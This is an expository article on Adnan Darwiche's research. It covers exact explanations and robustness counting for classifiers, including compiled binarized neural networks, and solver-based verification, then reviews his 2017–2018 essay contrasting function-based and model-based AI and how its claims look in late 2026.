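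*A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features* (2023), by Chunxi Ji and Darwiche, lets a reason combine several ranges. The yes decision then has two explanations that are more informative: the patient is at least 18 with a BMI of at least 27, or at least 40 with a BMI of at least 25.

Necessary reasons also improve. Under the 2022 definition, the patient's age is a necessary reason because changing it can reverse the decision, as a change to 17 would, though a change to 30 would not. The new reason is "at least 18", and any change that violates this condition reverses the decision.

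In the tutorial, Darwiche derives all these explanations from a single formula that represents the reasons for the classifier's decision. He also covers classifiers with more than two decisions. Suppose a bank offers an applicant a small loan and the applicant wants to know how to get a large one. A program can merge "small loan" and "no loan" into one class and compute the necessary reasons for being in that class. These reasons show what the applicant would have to change to get the large loan.

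### Neural networks

A neural network consists of many simple units called neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If the network's inputs are all 0 or 1 and each neuron outputs 1 when its sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise, then every neuron is a Boolean formula. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, give the example of a neuron that outputs 1 if

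1.15 × A + 0.95 × B − 1.05 × C ≥ 0.52

Either A or B is enough when C is 0, but both are required when C is 1. A compiler can find such formulas with the 2003 algorithm because this type of neuron makes decisions in the same way as a naive Bayes classifier. It then connects the formulas according to the network's wiring and compiles the result into a tractable circuit.

In 2019, Darwiche's group had tried another method, which covered only a chosen region of possible inputs. A learning algorithm built a decision diagram, and a SAT solver searched for an input on which the diagram and the network gave different outputs. The algorithm corrected the diagram after each such input until the solver could find no more. The researchers could then count the network's errors in that region and look for what those errors had in common.

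The 2020 experiments covered all possible inputs. Shi and her co-authors trained small networks to distinguish two handwritten digits in black-and-white images of 16 × 16 pixels. Each network had two layers of filters, which reduced the image to a 7 × 7 grid and then a 3 × 3 grid, followed by a single output neuron. A network trained to distinguish 0 from 1 correctly classified 98.74% of the test images. Its circuit, an SDD, had 5,900 nodes. For one image of a 0, three white pixels were a sufficient reason, meaning the network would classify the image as 0 whatever the other 253 pixels were.

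They then trained two networks of the same design to distinguish 1 from 2, changing only the random numbers that training started from.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test images | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Average robustness, all possible images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Highest robustness of any image | 27 | 13 |
| Average robustness, test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |

The second network is easier to fool than the first, a difference that accuracy alone would not have revealed. Changing one pixel was enough to fool it on some test images. The averages over all 2²⁵⁶ possible images exaggerate the practical difference, since nearly all of those images look like noise. On real digits, the first network was still more robust, but by a smaller margin.

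The 2²⁵⁶ images are too many to check one by one, so the program starts with the circuit for all the images that the network labels 1. It removes those whose label would change if a single pixel changed, which are the images with robustness 1. Repeating the step on the remaining images removes those with robustness 2, and so on. The program counts the images at each stage. Counting is quick on an SDD, but building the circuit for the next stage can take exponential time.

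### Asking a solver instead

João Marques-Silva, Alexey Ignatiev, Nina Narodytska and others compute the same explanations without compiling the classifier. They write the classifier as logical constraints and query a solver. A standard procedure starts by fixing all the features of a case at their actual values, then frees them one at a time. Each time, the solver checks whether the decision could now change. If it could, the program fixes that feature again. The features still fixed at the end are a sufficient reason.

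For "(A and B) or C" with all three features true, the output stays yes when the program frees A and then B. If it also freed C, the output could become no, so it keeps C fixed and returns {C}. If the program starts with C, it returns {A, B} instead. It needs only one solver call per feature, but it finds only one reason, which depends on the order of the features.

Researchers also began using solvers to check neural networks before Darwiche's group compiled them. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, which Narodytska and four colleagues published in 2018, introduced the first exact translation of a deep neural network into a Boolean formula.

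Shi and colleagues accept that solvers can handle larger networks. To find the robustness of one decision, a solver only has to search for a single nearby input that gets a different answer. Calculating a network's average robustness requires counting the inputs at each level of robustness, which is harder. Compilation is most useful for questions like this, or for answering many questions about the same classifier.

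LIME and Anchors, two popular explanation programs, treat the classifier as a black box and use only its outputs on selected inputs. They work on much larger systems, but their explanations are not guaranteed to hold. An anchor, for example, is a set of feature values that makes the same decision very likely, while a sufficient reason makes it certain.

### How large the classifiers can be

The main objection to exact explanations is that they are feasible only for small or simple classifiers. Shi and her co-authors ran into this limit with a single neuron that had 256 inputs. When they kept two digits of each weight, they could compile the neuron, and it was still 98.6% accurate. The diagrams grew exponentially with the number of digits, and at five digits all ten attempts ran out of memory. The filters in their networks were easier to compile, partly because each neuron in the first layer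 takes only nine pixels as input.

Solvers can handle larger networks, but not ones as large as those in wide use. Yang, Tan and colleagues wrote in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) that most exact methods for binarized networks, whose neurons output a single bit, are limited to "toy-sized" examples with hundreds of neurons and a few layers. Translating even a few hundred neurons into an ordinary Boolean formula can produce millions of variables and clauses. A solver that works on neurons without this translation can handle thousands, but it does not produce proofs that another program can check.

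Yang and colleagues built a solver that does both. On benchmark questions about robustness, it gave answers with checked proofs for 99% of the yes-or-no questions, compared with 62% for the best earlier method. For counting questions, the figure rose from 4% to 86%, though the counts are approximate, with a stated margin of error and level of confidence. The results weaken the case for compilation, since counting was its main advantage over solvers.

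Other verification programs calculate bounds on what each layer of a network can output. They can handle much larger networks and more general types of network, but they have repeatedly given wrong answers in annual competitions. Yang and his co-authors found a bug in their own solver when one of its proofs failed the check. Another approach is integer programming, a technique for optimizing over whole numbers. Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, report that the natural way of applying it often produces problems that are hard to solve, and propose two improvements.

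For other classifiers, the difficulty depends on the type of classifier and on how many explanations someone wants. Darwiche's tutorial cites fast methods that find one sufficient reason for any decision tree or naive Bayes classifier, and solver-based methods for random forests, which combine the votes of many trees. *ReasonX* (2026) is therefore too pessimistic, if one reason is enough, when it describes sufficient reasons as practical only for some kinds of decision tree. *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (2023) gives evidence that finding all sufficient reasons is hard even for decision trees and OBDDs.

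### The classifier and the world

A sufficient reason holds for every combination of the other features, including combinations that never occur, so it can be longer than necessary. Suppose that in practice every case with feature A also has feature B. Then A alone is enough for the classifier "(A and B) or C" to output yes, but the sufficient reason is still {A, B}. If someone supplies the rule "if A, then B", a program can correct this by computing reasons for the formula "if the rule holds, the classifier outputs yes", which simplifies to "A or C".

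A more basic objection is that these reasons explain why the classifier gave an answer, not whether the answer is correct. Three white pixels guarantee that the network will answer 0, even when the image is not a 0. Shi, Darwiche and their co-authors demonstrated this by filling in the other pixels so that the image looked like a 1, which the network still labelled 0. They concluded that the network was "not learning the conceptual differences" between the digits, only which pixels best separated the training images. Because the circuit reproduces the network's behaviour exactly, including its mistakes, someone who knows what a 0 looks like must judge whether the answer is right.

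## His argument about deep learning

In November 2016 Darwiche drafted an essay about neural networks. Colleagues liked it, but one warned him about its negative tone, so he put it aside and tried out the ideas in talks. A workshop at UCLA's law school and conversations with computer scientists outside AI persuaded him to release it in July 2017 as *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* *Communications of the ACM* made a revised version its cover article in October 2018.

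The title of Darwiche's essay goes back to a lecture by Judea Pearl, who inspired the essay. Pearl said that eagles and snakes see better than any machine, yet cannot build a telescope. At the time, some people were saying that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, had reached human-level intelligence. Darwiche thought such claims were distorting research and frightening the public, and he wanted to describe more exactly what had just happened in AI.

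### Functions and models

If blowing air into a balloon raises a lever resting on top of it, you could record the lever's height for different amounts of air and fit a curve that predicts the height from the air. Darwiche calls this the function-based approach. The curve may be all you need, but it doesn't describe how the air raises the lever. It can't explain why the lever doesn't rise in proportion to the air, or predict what happens if someone pinches the balloon. The model-based approach can do both because it represents the mechanism and reasons about it.

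A neural network is a much more elaborate curve. To find a dog wearing a hat in a photograph, it calculates the answer directly from the pixels, whereas a model-based program would have to reason with knowledge about dogs and hats. Both approaches can involve learning. For example, a program can estimate a Bayesian network's probabilities from data, but it still has to reason with the network to get answers. In his April 2017 slides, *On Model-Based vs Model-Blind Approaches to Artificial Intelligence*, Darwiche also called the function-based approach, more bluntly, "model-blind".

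He accepted that a function can capture any behaviour, since behaviour is a mapping from what an agent senses to what it thinks or does. But he thought the function for a given task might be too large to store and evaluate, or that researchers might not have enough examples to learn it.

You could add "pinched" as another input to the balloon's curve, but each addition may make the function much larger. Darwiche borrows Pearl's comparison of a map with a list of left and right turns. If a road on the route is closed, the list is useless, but a driver with a map can find another way. Ten roads that may each be open or closed give 1,024 possible situations, and writing directions for every situation becomes impractical as the number of roads grows.

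This argument rules out a separate entry for every situation, but a compact function doesn't need one. Darwiche's own circuits cover billions of situations in a small diagram by reusing the same parts across situations. Whether a neural network can do something similar has to be settled task by task, and he treats it as an open question for most of the essay.

### Why neural networks succeeded

Textbooks had described neural networks for decades, so Darwiche attributed their sudden success to two other developments. Researchers had become better at fitting functions, thanks to more data, faster computers and better statistical methods. They had also found that some tasks, such as recognising objects in certain kinds of images, have functions simple enough for a network to represent and learn, which he considered a discovery about the tasks more than about the networks.

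His other explanation, which he thought most people had overlooked, was that standards had dropped. Government intelligence was a main use for early machine translation, and a bad translation could set off a political crisis, so researchers measured how far a program fell short of 100% accuracy. Someone looking at a French web page today is happy to get the gist, so success is measured by how far the program has risen above 0%. Similarly, a telephone system that fails to recognize what a caller says can transfer the call to a person, and an image search for cats does little harm if it returns a dog.

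Some colleagues objected that he had left out real breakthroughs in training, such as dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it relies less on any one part. Darwiche replied that he had already counted these among the better statistical methods. He did not mean to belittle them, but he thought the label mattered for predicting what would come next. A passenger beside you on a plane will be impressed and satisfied if you say that AI advanced through data, computing power and function fitting, but may start to worry about killer robots if you say that researchers have discovered a new theory of the mind.

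He met another objection in March 2017, at a deep learning workshop at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. Researchers there said that a network learns a representation of its task, not just a function, because its designers choose an architecture to suit the task. Darwiche called this "function engineering". Choosing an architecture limits which functions the network can learn, much as drawing the arrows of a Bayesian network limits which probability distributions it can express, and in both cases the data determine the parameters.

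He argued that the field most needed a theory of "cognitive functions", such as the mapping from sounds to words. It would list these functions and establish how large a network each one requires, how easily a program can learn it and how well a simpler function can approximate it. Researchers already had a theory of this kind for Boolean formulas, and his and Marquis's compilation map is part of it. One talk at the workshop presented very simple functions that the usual training methods fail to learn. Some people dismissed the result because those functions had no practical importance, but Darwiche saw this as a reason to find out which functions are important in practice.

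### Animals and Go

Darwiche argued that the tasks neural networks had mastered by then "barely rise to the level of abilities possessed by many animals". Cats navigate better than self-driving cars, dogs react to human speech, and African grey parrots imitate it. None of these animals has anything like human intelligence, so a machine with similar abilities need not have it either.

One objection was that no animal can play Go, yet the program AlphaGo had beaten the world champion in 2016. Darwiche replied that performance and intelligence are different, since a calculator is better than any person at arithmetic. He also denied that AlphaGo was a neural network. It contained two networks, but it also searched through possible moves and countermoves, used estimates of who was winning to cut the search short, and learned by playing against itself. These techniques had been in development for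 about fifty years.

AlphaGo was a good example of the combination of functions and models that Darwiche wanted to see more of. He did not know whether a single fitted function could ever play Go as well. By 2018 researchers had built single functions that played Go, but they were weaker than AlphaGo.

Some colleagues suggested that Darwiche use the term "perception functions" instead of "cognitive functions", because deep learning had mostly succeeded at seeing and hearing. He agreed about the successes but kept his term, because nothing known at the time ruled out functions approximating higher forms of thought. He left open whether they would, and noted that doing so might require impractically large networks.

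### Explanations that need a model

A patient will want to know why a medical program recommends surgery. Courts will ask why a self-driving car killed someone, because they cannot assign blame without an explanation. In 2017 Darwiche wrote that models can answer such questions "but functions cannot". In the 2018 version he made the milder claim that models are easier to interpret and can support more kinds of explanation.

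He had to soften the claim because other researchers were already explaining functions, and he was himself working on formal reasons for classifiers' decisions. These explanations identify the inputs that mattered. He called them useful but limited, and used a fire alarm to illustrate the limit.

Suppose a function has learned to predict when a fire alarm will sound, and someone asks why it predicts that the alarm will sound now. The explanation may be that there is a fire. That accounts for the prediction but does not show whether the alarm responds to heat or to smoke. If it responds to smoke, a guest who lights a cigarette may set it off without a fire. A person who knows the mechanism can foresee this without having seen it happen. To predict it, the function would need smoke as an input and training examples that include smokers or other sources of smoke.

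People can also use a model to find new ways to act. Someone who knows only that a diet prevents heart disease can recommend the diet, but knowing that it works by lowering cholesterol lets them look for a drug that lowers cholesterol further.

After reading an early draft, several researchers told Darwiche that safety and fairness raise the same problem. To guarantee either property, engineers have to reason about the system, and data alone may not be enough. Darwiche added both to his argument for models. They support it less well than the alarm example does, because his own group can prove that a classifier is biased by compiling it, without a model of the world outside it.

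### Bullied by success

Darwiche's last argument was that a successful method can push a whole field of researchers into neglecting the alternatives. He called such a field "bullied by success". His first example was expert systems, the programs of the 1980s that applied rules collected from human specialists. Stanford set up a separate master's degree for them, and he was in its last class. He recalled hearing that ordinary computer science could damage the thinking needed to build an expert system. Researchers eventually found that these programs could solve a much narrower range of problems than they had hoped, and the field went into a slump.

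Darwiche's next example came from his own side. When researchers began using probability to solve everyday reasoning problems that they had failed to solve with logic, AI departments almost stopped teaching logic. Researchers later wanted to attach probabilities to complex logical sentences and found that few people still had the skills. Neural networks had also gone without recognition for a long time.

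He did not blame anyone in particular. Companies exploit what works, and academics need grants, papers and students. A young vision researcher told him that top conferences would no longer accept a vision paper without some deep learning. Each choice makes sense for the person who makes it, but together they can harm the science.

Darwiche saw some merit in the argument that if more data and computing power keep producing results, everyone should work on getting more of both. But expert systems had also looked unstoppable, and he thought the progress of neural networks had not yet lasted long enough to show where it would end.

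### Risk and policy

Under the heading of misconceptions, Darwiche's slides list warnings from Stephen Hawking, who said that full AI could end the human race, and Elon Musk, who called it "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In both versions of the essay, Darwiche wrote that recent progress was "nothing close to a breakthrough that justifies worrying about doomsday scenarios". In 2017 he said that public fear of superintelligence "can only be attributed to" poor descriptions of that progress, but by 2018 he said it was "partly due to" them.

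Darwiche wrote that even limited AI could lead to autonomous systems that pose many kinds of risk, and that its effect on jobs and safety might be substantial. He compared these concerns with earlier ones about autopilots and cash machines, and thought "automation" was a better headline for them than "AI". He believed they required serious technical, policy and regulatory work.

In the 2017 version, Darwiche mentions a suggestion by Eric Horvitz, an AI researcher at Microsoft, to put some AI systems through trials, as regulators do with new drugs. Darwiche proposed labels as well, since the name "self-driving car" may have led some drivers to trust their cars too much. He also passed on a warning from the computer scientist Michael Wellman, who said the surprising success of deep learning should remind people that AI can advance suddenly.

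Darwiche claimed that the achievements of the time were no evidence that dangerous AI was close. He did not say that it was impossible, and he did not give a date or probability for it.

### Reception

Most of the recorded responses came from people who already worked with models or logic. Days after the essay's release, de Campos (2017) recommended the essay in *AI position paper*, a message to a mailing list on imprecise probabilities, because it matched what he had just said about machine learning at a conference. Pearl (2018) similarly argued in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* that learning machines need "the guidance of a model of reality" to reach human-level intelligence.

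Geffner's *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* (2018) cited the essay and developed the contrast further. He compared learned functions to fast, intuitive thinking, and solvers, which compute answers from a model, to slow, deliberate thinking. A learner answers quickly after long training, while a solver can start on a new problem at once but needs time to work it out. Geffner thought general intelligence would need both. Vaishak Belle, of the University of Edinburgh, later cited Darwiche in a defence of symbolic logic, which he said still met with "criticism and hesitancy".

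Nobody appears to have published a rebuttal. The best-documented objections are therefore those that Darwiche chose to report himself.

### The claims in late 2026

AI systems have now proved famous open conjectures, and they often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. No animal can do either, so Darwiche's comparison with animals no longer describes what AI can do. In 2017 he asked whether deep learning could match a competent middle-school pupil on a science test, and AI now far exceeds that standard.

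His point about calculators, that excellent performance does not prove intelligence, still applies. But a calculator does one kind of task, while a single language model can write programs, work on proofs and discuss almost any subject. According to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), the philosophers Eddy Chen and David Danks and two colleagues argue that language models already have human-level intelligence. Other philosophers disagree, including Patrick Lin, who objected in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* that the argument seemed to rely on judging minds by behaviour alone.

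Lower standards cannot explain the new proofs either. A reader may accept a rough translation, but a proof checker, a program that tests every step of a proof, rejects the whole proof if any step is invalid. Darwiche had asked how well functions would perform under stricter measures of success, and proof checking is about as strict as a measure can be.

The rest of his argument depends on whether these systems are fitted functions or the fusion of functions and models that he called for. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text. When it reasons in steps, it evaluates the same fitted function repeatedly, adding each output to the next input. Guy Van den Broeck, a UCLA colleague who had encouraged Darwiche to finish the essay, compares this kind of reasoning with symbolic reasoning in the slides *Symbolic Reasoning in the Age of Large Language Models* (2025).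 He describes the language model's reasoning as learned from data, unlimited in scope and correct on many problems. Symbolic reasoning is correct on all the problems it covers, but it covers fewer and can take too long.

If today's systems are fitted functions, functions can do much more higher-level thinking than Darwiche expected, though no more than he allowed was possible. The philosopher John Searle had imagined a person who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding a word. Darwiche objected, in a footnote to the 2017 version, that no function of limited size could imitate competence in Chinese. That objection now looks wrong, because language models converse in Chinese and each is a network of fixed size.

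The case for combining the two approaches is strongest where a system also searches for proofs and uses a proof checker. The checker applies explicit rules of logic exactly, which is a pure form of the model-based approach. Geffner described AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, as "an effective integration of a learner and a solver", and a network that proposes steps for a checker to test has a similar design. If AI came to prove hard theorems this way, its success supports Darwiche's call to combine the two approaches.

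The checker helps to find a proof if its rejections guide the search, but not if it only confirms a proof that the network has already written. Software agents are harder to classify. They run their programs and read the error messages, but an error message is closer to new data than to a model of the problem. Researchers could measure how much each part contributes by removing the search and the checker and testing what the network can still do. Darwiche's definitions do not settle the matter, because he described functions as quick to evaluate without any reasoning, and a network that works through a problem for hours does not fit that description well.

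The theory Darwiche asked for is still missing. Luc De Raedt, who works on combining neural networks with symbolic solvers, called for "unifying frameworks, formal models, and theories" in WASP's *WASF 2026 explores the foundations of neurosymbolic AI* (2026), so that researchers can understand what current techniques can and cannot do. But neural networks have not gone into a slump as expert systems did, and they are still improving eight years after the essay appeared in print.

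His argument about explanation has held up better, although the balloon is no longer a good test of it, because a language model can predict what will happen if someone pinches the balloon. A commenter on Daily Nous quoted Chen, Danks and their colleagues as saying that, to have a world model, a system need only be able to predict how things would turn out under other conditions. A language model that reliably gets such questions right meets that standard, but Darwiche would also require it to represent the mechanism, which correct answers alone cannot prove. His legal concern is separate, since a system may model the balloon correctly and still give a false account of why it recommended surgery. In *Towards Causal AI*, a talk from September, Bareinboim (2026) still listed causal reasoning and explanation among the abilities that people should expect of an intelligent system.

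Darwiche based his judgement about doomsday scenarios on what AI could do in 2017 and 2018, when it succeeded mainly in products that could tolerate mistakes. That reason no longer holds, but this alone does not show that such scenarios are likely. He appears to have made no public statement about language models or AI risk since 2022, and his papers since then deal mostly with causal inference and explanation.
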